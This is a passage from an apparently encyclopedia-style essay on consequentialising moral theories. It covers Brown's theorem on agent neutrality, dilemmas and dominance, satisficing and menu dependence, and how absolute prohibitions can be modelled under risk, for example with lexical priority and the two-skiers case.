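In both cases you may help yourself or help others. But you may not keep one tablet and give the other away, because one tablet wouldn't relieve your pain and giving both away is higher on both rankings.

The number ten is arbitrary, and the second ranking seems designed to produce the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes both points and adds that Portmore has tried to do better with more sophisticated theories. Someone who gives the aspirin away also counts as maximising only in the weaker sense, because no option ranks above theirs, but theirs does not rank at least as high as every other option.

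### Why rewrite a theory?

People rewrite moral theories as rankings for three reasons. Portmore and Amartya Sen are *earnest* consequentialisers, who want a better theory than the one they started with. They see something compelling in the idea that bringing about the highest-ranked outcome is always permissible, and they want to combine it with verdicts that people can accept.

*Notational* consequentialisers, such as Dreier in later work, think a moral theory and its rewritten version are the same theory in different words, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, a deontologist who argues with someone holding the rewritten version isn't really disagreeing with them.

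*Pragmatic* consequentialisers don't have to believe the rewritten theory. Seth Lazar, for instance, rewrites his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people don't know all the facts.

S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the earnest and notational projects are incompatible. If a theory and its rewritten version are really the same theory, the rewritten version can't be more attractive than the original. So Portmore and Dreier can't both be right, though people often treat them as allies.

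Dreier's view depends on the idea that calling one outcome better than another just means that we should choose it. Andrew Schroeder replies with a theory from Robert Nozick, which tells us to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and we can trade one person's against another's, while the rule against sacrifice only sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden. It seems natural for someone who holds this theory to say that happiness makes outcomes better and the rule limits what we may do to improve them, so they can think that a killing would make things better and still be wrong.

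A case from Frank Jackson also counts against Dreier. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, dreadful things if I raise only my left, and acceptable things if I raise neither or only my right. I could raise both, but I know that if I raise my left arm I won't raise my right. Some philosophers say I shouldn't raise my left arm, because dreadful things would follow. Others say I should, because I ought to raise both. They disagree about what I ought to do even though they agree about how good every outcome is. So "has the highest-ranked outcome" doesn't seem to mean the same as "ought to be done".

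### Kantian utilitarians

Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, sets out a more ambitious conclusion that people might draw from all this rewriting:

1. Consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues by counting them among the consequences.
2. Theories based on rights, duties or virtues cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences.
3. So it is better to be a consequentialist, and perhaps virtually impossible not to be one.

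In support of premise 2, Peterson says that a consequentialist can think it right to murder a friend if this prevents enough other deaths, but that doing so is always wrong on the standard versions of the rival theories.

But Kantians can also rewrite other theories in their own terms. Portmore observes that we can "Kantianise" utilitarianism. We start with the principle that an act is permissible if and only if it treats humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. We then add that people treat humanity as an end if and only if they give equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximising total utility. The resulting Kantian theory gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism.

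Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, has an even cruder method, which is to list one commandment for each verdict. If a utilitarian thinks it wrong to kill Jones today, the list includes "DON'T kill Jones". Shelly Kagan has compared such lists to shopping lists, and they hardly look like theories. Baumann suggests making them more general with W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. A duty to keep promises can then stay on the list even though the utilitarian sometimes wants us to break them. Not every principle is flexible enough for this. If acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and we know who those people are, nothing we add will yield the verdict that one of them should suffer to benefit outsiders.

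Still, Kant's principle is flexible enough to undermine premise 2. Peterson judges Kantians by the standard version of their theory, while allowing consequentialists to change what counts as a consequence and to give each person a separate ranking. If both sides may depart from the standard versions, the asymmetry disappears. Portmore argues in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* that textbooks are wrong to treat deontology and consequentialism as mutually exclusive.

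Premise 1 is also harder to establish than the recipe suggests. Peterson thinks the ranking needs cardinal numbers so that we can also use it when outcomes are uncertain. The obvious way to get them is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but many non-consequentialists would reject two of its axioms. Some believe in moral dilemmas between incomparable options, which conflicts with completeness. Others share Nozick's view that imposing even a slight risk of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, which conflicts with continuity.

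Peterson gets around this by using people's doubts about what is right, together with a theorem that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Suppose Brutus thinks there is a 60% chance that asking Caesar to resign is morally best, a 30% chance that imprisoning him is, and a 10% chance that murdering him is. Luce's theorem lets us give the three options the utilities 6, 3 and 1, or any multiple of these. It assumes that if Brutus removes murder from the options, the odds between the other two stay at 2 to 1.

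These numbers are cardinal, but they measure how sure Brutus is, not how much is at stake. Peterson mentions someone who is 99% sure that they ought to return a library book today. If their only options are returning the book and keeping it, the utilities are 99 and 1. The same utilities apply to not committing a murder and committing it, if someone is 99% sure that they ought not to. Anyone who used these numbers to weigh risks would treat an overdue book as seriously as a murder.

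### Where does the ranking come from?

The easiest way to get a ranking is to work backwards from the original theory's verdicts, placing the outcomes of the acts it permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. Portmore calls this the Footian Procedure. The ranking is guaranteed to give the same verdicts as the theory if those verdicts have the structure of a ranking, but Campbell Brown has argued that some theories' verdicts do not.

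But we can't learn anything new from the procedure. Suppose Abe discovers that the person he made his promise to got it by lying. We have to decide whether he may break the promise before we can say whether the outcome in which he breaks it still ranks below the one in which he keeps it. The ranking is a more elaborate version of writing ones beside right acts and zeros beside wrong ones, and it gives no more support to the specification claim.

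Brown also worried that if consequentialism can match every rival theory, it no longer tells us anything. This is true of consequentialism as a family of theories, but any particular ranking still rules some acts out. Gade goes further and argues that every ethical theory is already consequentialist, without any rewriting. But Gade counts constitutive and logical consequences as well as causal ones, a notion so broad that it's hard to see what we would learn about Kant from being told he was a consequentialist.

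Earnest consequentialisers try to avoid working backwards. In what Portmore calls the Coherentist Procedure, we start with judgements about both which outcomes people ought to prefer and which acts are right, and adjust each in light of the other. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. I can think that Sergio ought to save the larger group and also that I ought to prefer that he saves the smaller one. So what I ought to prefer doesn't simply follow from what Sergio ought to do.

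This procedure can fail, which counts in its favour because it shows that the ranking is not trivial. Suppose a theory implies that turning my daughter in to the police would be the better act, but I'm convinced that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. I can't keep both judgements if the better act must have the higher-ranked outcome. Portmore would have me revise one of them, even if the new theory no longer matches the old one exactly. But constructing the ranking takes a good deal of moral judgement, so it doesn't help the specification claim either.

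Mark Schroeder raises a different doubt, about what an agent-relative ranking is a ranking of. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by which are better, and we understood that word before we did any moral theory. On the agent-relative version, people ought to bring about what is "good-relative-to" them. Suppose someone proposed instead that people ought to bring about what is "orange-relative-to" them, and defined this as whatever gives the right verdicts. It would be the same theory with a different label. If we find the version with "good" more attractive, we must think we already understand the phrase, and Schroeder doubts that we do.

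Portmore answers that one outcome ranks above another, relative to Abe, if Abe has more reason to prefer it. This gives the ranking a meaning we can grasp in advance, but it may not preserve what attracted people to consequentialism. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that the attraction comes from judging acts by their outcomes in a way that leaves no difference between killing and letting die. On this view, consequentialisers who say that killing is worse have given up the idea they hoped to keep.

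### Bad because wrong, or wrong because bad?

A ranking that matches every verdict of a deontological theory may not show that deontologists were consequentialists all along. Brown compares finding one to hiring someone to paint your red house blue and discovering that they have left it red and built a blue replica next door. Baumann compares the deontological theory and its consequentialist counterpart to scientific theories that fit all the same observations but explain them differently, so which moral theory gives the correct explanation would still be open.

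E. F. Carritt in 1928 and Ross in 1939 argued that consequentialists get the explanation backwards. On their view, if broken promises are bad, that is only because it is wrong to break them. Similarly, one might say Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word *because* he is not allowed to break it. Portmore replies that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes, but his argument for maximising already relied on this claim, so the reply won't persuade anyone who rejected the claim there.

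Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard have a newer version of the complaint. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why killing the sixth would be wrong is about that person, whom you would be using as a mere means. According to Howard, the consequentialiser must say instead that you ought to prefer a world in which your own hands are clean, which seems self-indulgent.

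Portmore answers that the explanation can have several links:

1. The sixth stranger has a value that gives you a duty to respect them.
2. Because of this duty, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use them as a mere means.
3. So, in your ranking, that outcome is above the one in which you kill them and save the five.
4. So it is wrong to kill them.

The explanation still begins with the victim, so the charge of self-indulgence fails. But the ranking now explains little. The five strangers each have the same value as the sixth, so that value alone can't show that you should prefer the outcome in which the five die. The difference is that *you* owe the sixth stranger respect. If that settles what you should prefer, it also seems to settle what you should do, and skipping steps 2 and 3 would apparently leave nothing unexplained.

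Rewriting a theory as a ranking can also change what the theory is about. Frances Kamm holds that we may not sacrifice some people for others because people are inviolable. As Andrew Schroeder notes, our actions can violate a person but can't make anyone more or less inviolable. Someone rewriting Kamm's theory can rank outcomes that contain violations low, but disvaluing violations isn't the same as valuing inviolability.

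Critics who want an objection that survives rewriting therefore have to object to something other than the theory's verdicts. In *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, Fischer revisits the old complaint that consequentialists ignore the boundaries between one person's life and another's. Fischer thinks existing versions of the complaint often target parts of the theory that a consequentialist could amend, and proposes a version meant to work against subtler forms of consequentialism too.

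### Rankings for practical use

Pragmatic consequentialisers can dismiss most of these objections because they don't claim that the ranking explains anything. Andrew Schroeder warns them that a ranking can still affect which questions people ask and which options they notice.

Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, for example, ask deontologists how they would rank an act with an even chance of fulfilling an obligation or of being morally neutral. The question makes sense if an act is a gamble over outcomes. But a Kantian may judge an act by its maxim, the principle on which the person acts. The act then either fulfils the obligation or doesn't, whatever happens afterwards, so the question makes no sense. Schroeder is more hopeful about Lazar's project, which has a narrower purpose and takes more care to preserve what deontologists believe.

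Schroeder's main example from economics is the disability-adjusted life year, a summary measure of a population's health that economists use to compare the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. In its simplest form, the measure ignores how health is distributed. If one programme would save 100 of these years among people who are already healthy, and another would save 99 among the sickest people in the country for the same money, the first ranks higher. Economists know how to add a concern for distribution, but in 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure for ethical values only where there was a consensus. He cited much evidence that most people care about distribution, but the evidence conflicted on the details, so he left distribution out and the simplest version became the default. Schroeder thinks this has probably led officials to pay less attention to distribution than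 they believe they should, since they often use such figures without fully understanding what went into them. He recommends making a special effort to include distribution rather than waiting for a consensus.

Logicians face a similar problem. Paul McNamara's system for reasoning about duties and acts that go beyond duty requires a single ranking of possible worlds. Many deontologists would say that it is wrong for a doctor to secretly vaccinate children against their parents' wishes, or for a lawyer to trick a dying billionaire into leaving a fortune to a good cause, even though these acts make things better. A single ranking can place such acts no higher than just below the least good permissible act, alongside giving slightly too little to charity. McNamara has noted that going back to separate rankings for goodness and duty could distinguish these cases, but as far as Schroeder could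 find, he has never done so in print.

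## Which moral views cannot be rewritten that way?

Brown proved a theorem on exactly when a single ranking can match a theory's verdicts, and used it to argue that several familiar moral views cannot be consequentialised.

### Three conditions

Brown describes a theory's verdicts with a rightness function, which picks out the options that a given person may choose from a given menu. Each option is a possible world, meaning everything that would be the case if the person acted in a certain way. Any finite set of worlds counts as a menu, and anybody might face it. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, for every person and every menu, the right options are the highest-ranked options on that menu.

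Brown calls whatever people ought to maximise "the good". Consequentialism then tells people to maximise what they ought to maximise. This could be false, even though it sounds empty, because there may be no single thing that people ought to maximise. Eighteenth-century chemists similarly believed in a substance released by burning, which they named phlogiston, but burning releases no such substance.

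According to the theorem, a rightness function maximises exactly one complete ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: on any given menu, the same options are right for everyone.
- No moral dilemmas: every menu contains at least one right option.
- Dominance: if A is right and B is wrong on one menu, then B is wrong on every menu that contains A.

A single ranking guarantees all three. If everyone maximises the same ranking, the same options are right for everyone. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top option, so there are no dilemmas. If A is right and B is wrong when both are available, A ranks above B, so B can't be at the top of any menu that contains A.

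To prove the converse, we build the ranking from menus with only two options. Let B count as at least as good as A if B is right when A and B are the only options. At least one of the two must be right, because there are no dilemmas, so the ranking is complete. To show that it is transitive, suppose that B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, but C is not at least as good as A. Then:

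1. C is wrong in a choice between A and C, so A is right there. By dominance, C is also wrong when all three are available.
2. B is wrong when all three are available. Otherwise B would be right where C is wrong, and by dominance C would be wrong in a choice between B and C. But C is right in that choice, because it is at least as good as B.
3. A is wrong when all three are available. Otherwise A would be right where B is wrong, and B would be wrong in a choice between A and B, which it isn't.
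4. So all three options are wrong. That is a dilemma, and we assumed there were none.

The ranking also gives the correct verdicts on larger menus. If an option is right on a large menu, no other option there can rank above it, because dominance would then make it wrong. If an option is wrong, another option on the menu is right and, by dominance, ranks above it.

We need agent neutrality only to show that everyone has the same ranking. A theory that violates agent neutrality can still give each person a complete ranking of their own. But if one person's verdicts include a dilemma or violate dominance, no complete ranking fits even that person's verdicts.

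### One ranking for everybody

Deontologists forbid killing one innocent person even to prevent two other killings. Nozick called such prohibitions side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. He rejected the alternative of minimising violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights".

Side constraints are not agent-neutral, because the right choice between the same options can depend on who is choosing. If I am choosing between a world in which I violate a right and you don't, and one in which you do and I don't, I ought to choose the second. If you are choosing between them, you ought to choose the first.

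Agent-relative rankings allow for this, but Brown objects that there is then no single thing for everyone to maximise. One possible reply is that two runners in a race share the goal of winning, although each runner's win would be a different event. Perhaps we all ought to maximise respect for rights, each in our own case. To make this precise, we could rank pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone.

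Brown answers that if one ranking of pairs fits our verdicts, many do. Suppose I violate one right in one world and you violate one right in another. We could rank my world, from my position, above, below or level with your world, from yours. This makes no difference to what anyone should do, because nobody has to choose between being me in one world and being you in another.

I don't think this is much of an objection to agent-relative theories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility functions are not unique either, since we can choose the zero and the unit, but nobody concludes that people have no utilities. No choice depends on the comparisons that Brown's argument leaves open.

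Giving each person a separate ranking still requires that person's verdicts to fit a ranking. *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012) argues that they often won't, because almost any version of commonsense morality allows cases in which I have stronger reason to do B than A, stronger reason to do C than B, and stronger reason to do A than C. If the right option in each pair is the one I have stronger reason to choose, no ranking can match all three verdicts, even one that applies only to me.

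### When every option is wrong

David promises to call his wife at exactly five o'clock, then forgets this and promises to call a friend at the same time. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* uses this case to explain Peter Vallentyne's distinction between *prohibition* and *obligation* dilemmas. In a prohibition dilemma, every option is wrong, so David does wrong whether he calls his wife, his friend or nobody. In an obligation dilemma, David must call his wife and must also call his friend, although he can't do both.

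A hard choice is not always a moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord sets aside cases in which people cannot tell what is right. They risk doing wrong whatever they choose, but one of their options may be all right. A choice may also fall short of a dilemma when every option breaks some obligation, since one obligation may outweigh another. Regret doesn't prove that there was a dilemma, because it may be fitting even after a right choice.

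Some well-known views imply that there are genuine dilemmas. Suppose a theory holds that violating a right is always wrong, and that people's rights sometimes clash, so that someone has to violate one. Whatever that person does is then wrong.

No function can represent the verdict that every option on a finite menu is wrong. Even the trivial function that gives 1 to right acts and 0 to wrong ones fails, because the options all score 0, tie for the highest score and therefore all count as right. The representation claim is therefore false for any theory that includes such dilemmas.

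When there are infinitely many options, even classical utilitarianism can imply that you do wrong whatever you choose. Suppose God offers to make total happiness equal to any whole number you name. Whatever number you name, you could have named a higher one. David's case is different because he has only three options.

Peterson suggests making the ranking circular, so that something better is always available. This seems unpromising for David. A circle needs at least three options, so calling nobody would have to be one of them. If calling his wife is better than calling his friend, and calling his friend is better than calling nobody, the circle requires that calling nobody be better than calling his wife. Few people who believe in moral dilemmas would accept that. A circular ranking would also leave David open to money pumps.

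Suikkanen describes five other ways to construct a consequentialist theory with dilemmas, and gives cases in which each goes wrong:

| Construction | How a dilemma arises | Problem case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave gaps in the ranking, and permit only options at least as good as every other | Keeping a promise to a friend and sparing the friend pain are incomparable | If you meet a friend for coffee as you promised, a demon will give the friend 20 years of agony |
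| Permit only options whose outcomes reach a minimum value | Every outcome falls short | If you let go of a button, Timothy breaks an arm; if you hold it down, five billion people die |
| Use two rankings, and permit only options that come first on both | One call is best for David's wife, and the other is best for his friend | Buying one brand of soap is better for its makers and worse for their competitors |
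| Let the ranking depend on what the person actually does | Whichever option the person takes, another then ranks higher | David's choice of call need not change how the outcomes rank |
| Add impossible options to the menu | Calling both people at five would be better than calling either | Almost any choice, since we can usually imagine something better that we can't do |

As an example of the fourth construction, suppose we rank outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of people who actually exist. A couple want a child, but any child they had would wish never to have existed, and that wish would be stronger than the couple's. If they have the child, its wish counts and outweighs theirs, so it would have been better not to have it. If they don't, only the couple's wish counts, so it would have been better to have a child. The couple do wrong either way. But David's wife and friend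 exist and have the same preferences whichever of them he calls, so his case is not a dilemma under this theory.

The other four constructions imply too many dilemmas. Surely you may stand your friend up to save them from the demon, and you ought to let go of the button. We can avoid these results by adding restrictions. For example, we could hold that keeping promises and preventing pain are incomparable only when the pain is neither trivial nor terrible. But Suikkanen doubts that we have any reason to set the limits in a particular place, except that we want dilemmas where we already believed in them.

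Counting impossible options is easier to justify than the alternatives, because there is an independent reason to count some of them. It is David's fault that he can't keep both promises, so it may be fair to judge him against the option of keeping both. But this reason doesn't apply to every dilemma. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, someone else forces Sophie to choose which of her children will die, so it isn't her fault that she can't save both.

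Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that every other approach is inadequate. Talbot also thinks consequentialisers should consider how wrong an act is, and what people ought to do given that they will do something wrong. This would help with David's case, because calling his wife may be wrong compared with the impossible double call but is still less wrong than calling nobody. Peterson himself later made rightness a matter of degree. On his theory, which Andrić and Tanyi (2015) discuss in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, several moral aspects jointly determine an act's status and none reduces to the others. When these aspects clash, an act can be partly right, so David's options need not all be entirely wrong.

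If the restrictions really are arbitrary, what follows depends, Suikkanen thinks, on whether a theory and its rewritten version are the same theory. If they are, and we have no other good reason to believe in dilemmas, the arbitrary restrictions give us some reason to doubt that there are any. If we do have such a reason, it supports the restrictions too, but then we have learned nothing about dilemmas from the rewriting. If the two theories are different, faults in the rewritten one don't count against the original.

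Dreier rejects theories with dilemmas as implausible. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and thinks that ruling them out counts in consequentialism's favour because it shows that consequentialism has some content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the failure matters to some consequentialisers more than others. Notational and pragmatic consequentialisers need to match the verdicts of every plausible theory exactly, whereas earnest ones need only a theory that is better overall than its rivals, so they can abandon a verdict that doesn't fit.

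### Good enough

Michael Slote defended *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough even if a better one is available. In an example he used in the 1980s, a hotel manager finds that a poor family's car has broken down outside and offers them a cabin for free. She goes through the list of empty cabins until she finds one that is sound and big enough, and looks no further. Slote thought that she had acted well, even though there might have been a better cabin.

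Slote thought that satisficing could be reasonable even when only one's own good is at stake. Someone who has had a decent lunch may turn down a snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. Satisficing also answers a common complaint about consequentialism, that it rarely leaves us a choice because it requires us to do what is best. Suikkanen describes this in *Consequentialist Options* as a lack of freedom.

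Brown tests a version in which an option is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. His numbers can be applied to the hotel. On Monday, the empty cabins would give the family 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being. The manager has to reach 96, which is 0.8 times 120, so the cabins worth 100 and 120 are right and the one worth 80 is wrong. On Tuesday, the cabin worth 120 is full, but one worth 60 has become free. The manager now only has to reach 80, which is 0.8 times 100, so the cabin worth 80 is right.

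The two days' verdicts violate dominance. On Monday the cabin worth 100 was right and the one worth 80 was wrong, so dominance requires the cabin worth 80 to be wrong whenever the one worth 100 is available. No single ranking can produce both days' verdicts, because it would have to place the cabin worth 100 above the one worth 80 on Monday and level with it on Tuesday.

The main objection to satisficing is that it permits people to make things worse for no reason. Suppose the family has already settled into the cabin worth 100, and the manager goes to some trouble to move them to the one worth 80. Nobody benefits, but satisficing permits the move because 80 is good enough. Ben Bradley has raised this kind of objection. A satisficer could reply that people may fall short of the best only when doing better would require some sacrifice from them. But then whether the manager may fall short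 depends mainly on the sacrifice, rather than on whether the outcome is good enough.

Dominance is doubtful even if we reject satisficing, because Theodore Sider's theory, which lets people sacrifice their own interests, also violates it. Suppose you and a stranger both have headaches, and each headache takes one tablet to cure. With two tablets, the theory lets you cure both headaches or only the stranger's, but not only your own. With one, it lets you cure either headache. So curing only your own is wrong in the first case and right in the second, although curing only the stranger's is available and right in both. These verdicts seem quite sensible.

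Brown finds the same pattern in a theory for people who think we can't compare one person's well-being with another's. On this theory, an act is wrong only if some alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose we can give Sam two units of well-being, give Sam one, or give Chris one. Giving Sam one is wrong, because Sam could have two without Chris being worse off, while giving Chris one is right. If we can no longer give Sam two, both remaining options are right.

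We can accommodate all three theories by allowing gaps in the ranking and counting any option that nothing beats as one of the best. For the hotel, one cabin would be better than another only if the other is worth less than 0.8 times as much. The cabin worth 80 is then worse than the one worth 120, but nothing beats it on Tuesday. Brown objects that the verdicts don't show whether two cabins are equally good or incomparable, so again more than one ranking fits. A simpler problem is that satisficers think the cabin worth 100 *is* better than the one worth 80, and that the manager may sometimes choose the worse one anyway. The new ranking matches their verdicts by not counting the cabin worth 100 as better.

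### The last apple

A dinner guest who would like an apple sees only one left in the basket and politely takes nothing. Taking the last apple would be wrong, but if the host added another, taking one would be right. This example, from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), shows *menu dependence*, meaning that whether an option is right depends on what else is available. Satisficing is also menu-dependent, and so are rules for minimising regret, since they compare each option with the best one on the menu.

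Sen argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing the person's aims, values or norms. The guest's behaviour looks contradictory until we learn that it is greedy to take the last apple. In other cases, the menu matters because it gives the chooser information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner prefers chicken to steak but orders steak on seeing frog's legs on the menu, perhaps because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. If Sen is right, a moral theory that violates dominance need not be inconsistent.

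The usual reply is that we have described the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options. The guest can rank taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third, and always choose the highest-ranked option available. Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point about biscuits. Whether taking a biscuit is polite depends on more than the biscuit, and people care about being polite, so a realistic description of their options has to include whether each one is polite.

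This is a good reply to Sen's example, since the guest would give the same explanation. But Dietrich and List point out that if we include the whole menu in the description of each option, no option can appear on two menus. A ranking can then represent any verdicts, and it only lists them in a more cumbersome form.

Dietrich and List's alternative is to describe the options simply and state which properties matter. A meal is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu, but whether it is the most fattening meal depends on the others. Suppose a guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take either the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are left, the guest may take only the small one. No single ranking of the slices fits both cases, because the medium and small slices would have to tie in the first but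 not in the second. A rule against taking the biggest slice on offer explains both. Dietrich and List count a theory as consequentialist only if the properties that matter belong to the options regardless of context, so this rule is not consequentialist by their definition.

Side constraints offer a similar escape. Brown admits that some of the menus in his theorem are unrealistic, because they include worlds in which the person choosing never existed. If we consider only menus that people could really face, perhaps no world is ever on both your menu and mine, in which case agent neutrality would rule nothing out.

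If we accept every such reply, though, we lose the main benefit of a ranking, which is that we can use judgements about some menus to decide what to do on others. The manager could infer nothing about Tuesday from knowing that one cabin beats another on Monday. We would also lose the money pump argument. Mr S., whose preferences among three jobs formed a circle, could remove the circle by saying that being a full professor when the alternative was associate professor is not the same as being a full professor when the alternative was assistant professor.

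Gustafsson's test, which treats outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, would rule out Mr S.'s case but allow the polite guest's. It is less clear what the test implies about the hotel. A satisficer might care whether a cabin worth 80 falls far short of the best one available, while a utilitarian would say that the family's well-being is the same either way. We have to use moral judgement to settle this disagreement before we know what we are ranking.

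Describing the options in more detail doesn't help with dilemmas, because any complete ranking of David's three options still puts at least one at the top. People who believe that David does wrong whatever he does have to give up either the complete ranking or the idea that the best available option is always right.

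## Can an absolute prohibition be given a number?

Absolutists hold that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Kant thought this about breaking promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought it about knowingly punishing someone for a crime they did not commit. Suppose the rule is never to kill an innocent person. When people know what their acts will do, a ranking can match this rule in the same way it matched the Ten Commandments. But when an act only *might* kill someone, we need numbers to use the ranking, and these numbers are hard to find.

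### A penalty for killing

Suppose an objective function gives killing an innocent person a large finite penalty, −1,000,000, and scores each mild headache at −1. If killing an innocent person is the only way to prevent some headaches, the function forbids the killing when there are 999,999 headaches and requires it when there are 1,000,001. A bigger penalty only changes how many headaches it takes. This may be a sensible moral view, but it isn't absolutist, because enough headaches would always justify the killing.

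If the penalty for killing is infinite, no number of headaches can outweigh it. But any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so a slight risk of killing scores as badly as certain killing. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would each cure the disease, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a chance of one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously use the third. Yet if a death scores minus infinity, then using any of the drugs and letting the patient die all have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the function permits all four options.

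Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, proposed a model in which the outcome of an absolutely forbidden act scores minus infinity and that of an absolutely obligatory act scores plus infinity. This keeps the prohibition absolute, but, as Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, almost any act has some chance of being forbidden and some chance of being obligatory. Its expected utility is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A version of the model that uses very large finite numbers can distinguish between the three drugs, but its prohibitions are outweighed when enough is at stake.

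### Two numbers instead of one

One consideration has lexical priority over another if the second matters only when outcomes are equal on the first. Words in a dictionary are ordered this way, since the second letter matters only when the first is the same. We can give each outcome a pair of numbers, one for killings and one for headaches, and compare the headaches only when the killings are equal. An outcome with no killings and a billion headaches then ranks above one with a single killing and no headaches.

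We can combine the pair into one number if killings and headaches come in whole numbers. Let each killing add 1 to an outcome's badness score, the first headache ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. The headaches never add up to 1, so the outcome with fewer killings always gets the lower score.

A single function can represent any complete and transitive ranking as long as the options can be put in a list, even an endless one. In the proof for finite menus, we scored each option by counting the options it is at least as good as. To extend the proof to endless lists, we give the first option on the list a weight of ½, the second ¼, and so on, and add up the weights instead of counting.

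This doesn't work on a continuum, as the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose options differ in safety, which is the chance that they kill nobody, and in comfort. Both can take any value from 0 to 1, and safety has lexical priority. Suppose also that some function *u* gives each option a single number that matches the ranking. Then:

1. For any level of safety *s*, *u*(*s*, 1) is higher than *u*(*s*, 0), because more comfort is better when safety is equal. Between these two numbers there is an interval, which must contain a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers.
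2. If *t* is safer than *s*, then *u*(*t*, 0) is higher than *u*(*s*, 1), because safety comes first. So the interval for *t* lies wholly above the interval for *s*, and they contain different fractions.
3. So every level of safety has a fraction of its own.
4. But we can put all the fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every number between 0 and 1. There are not enough fractions to go round, so *u* cannot exist.

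No single function can therefore match this ranking on every menu, though a pair of numbers does so without difficulty.

Weighing risks also requires numbers that we can average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies single numbers only for people who accept continuity, and this ranking violates continuity because it puts a guaranteed headache above any gamble that might kill someone, however small the chance. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, we can use a list of numbers and average each position in the list separately. For the doctor, the average in the first position is −0.2, −0.01 or −0.00000001 with the three drugs, and −1 with no treatment. The third drug therefore ranks highest, as it should, and the prohibition is still absolute.

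### Two skiers

The rule is now too strict. Suppose your friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one in ten million chance of killing someone. Driving scores (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so the rule requires you to stay at home. It would require this even if a billion people had headaches. The second number, for headaches, matters only when two options carry exactly the same risk of killing, which hardly ever happens.

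*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) describes three choices for an absolutist. The first is to forbid any act that risks breaking the rule. Anscombe, who held that punishing the innocent is always wrong, would then have to oppose every criminal conviction, since any defendant might be innocent. The second is to apply the rule only when a violation is certain, which would be almost never. The third is to set a limit, say 5%, and let benefits justify only the risks below it.

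Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against such limits in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but never one who is innocently unaware of the danger. You think each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

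Since 4% is below the limit, you may shoot either skier alone. But the chance that neither is innocent is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. If you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is therefore 7.84%, which is over the limit, so you may not shoot both.

Sometimes two acts that are each permissible are impermissible together. If cutting either the red wire or the blue wire would defuse a bomb, but cutting both would set it off, you may cut either one but not both, because cutting one changes what cutting the other would do. But shooting the first skier doesn't change what you would achieve by shooting the second, or the risk that the second is innocent.

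### Which risks to add up

An absolutist might reply that we should judge each shot separately and ignore the total risk, but this seems to lead to an absurd result. If you are such a good marksman that you can kill both skiers with one bullet, that single act has a 7.84% risk, so you may not do it, even though you may kill them both with two bullets.

Tarsney defends the reply anyway. Deontologists already judge one choice at a time, since they say Abe may not break a promise today to stop himself from breaking two next week. If you could shoot either skier alone, you face two choices, even if you carry out both with one bullet. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice, and the limit forbids it. So you may fire that bullet only if you could have fired two separate ones instead. Tarsney admits this is very hard to believe.

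Alternatively, absolutists could add up all the risks a person takes and forbid any act that pushes the total over a limit. Huemer objects that, with a limit of 5%, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be 99% sure of guilt in the next trial, while a new juror would need to be only 95% sure.

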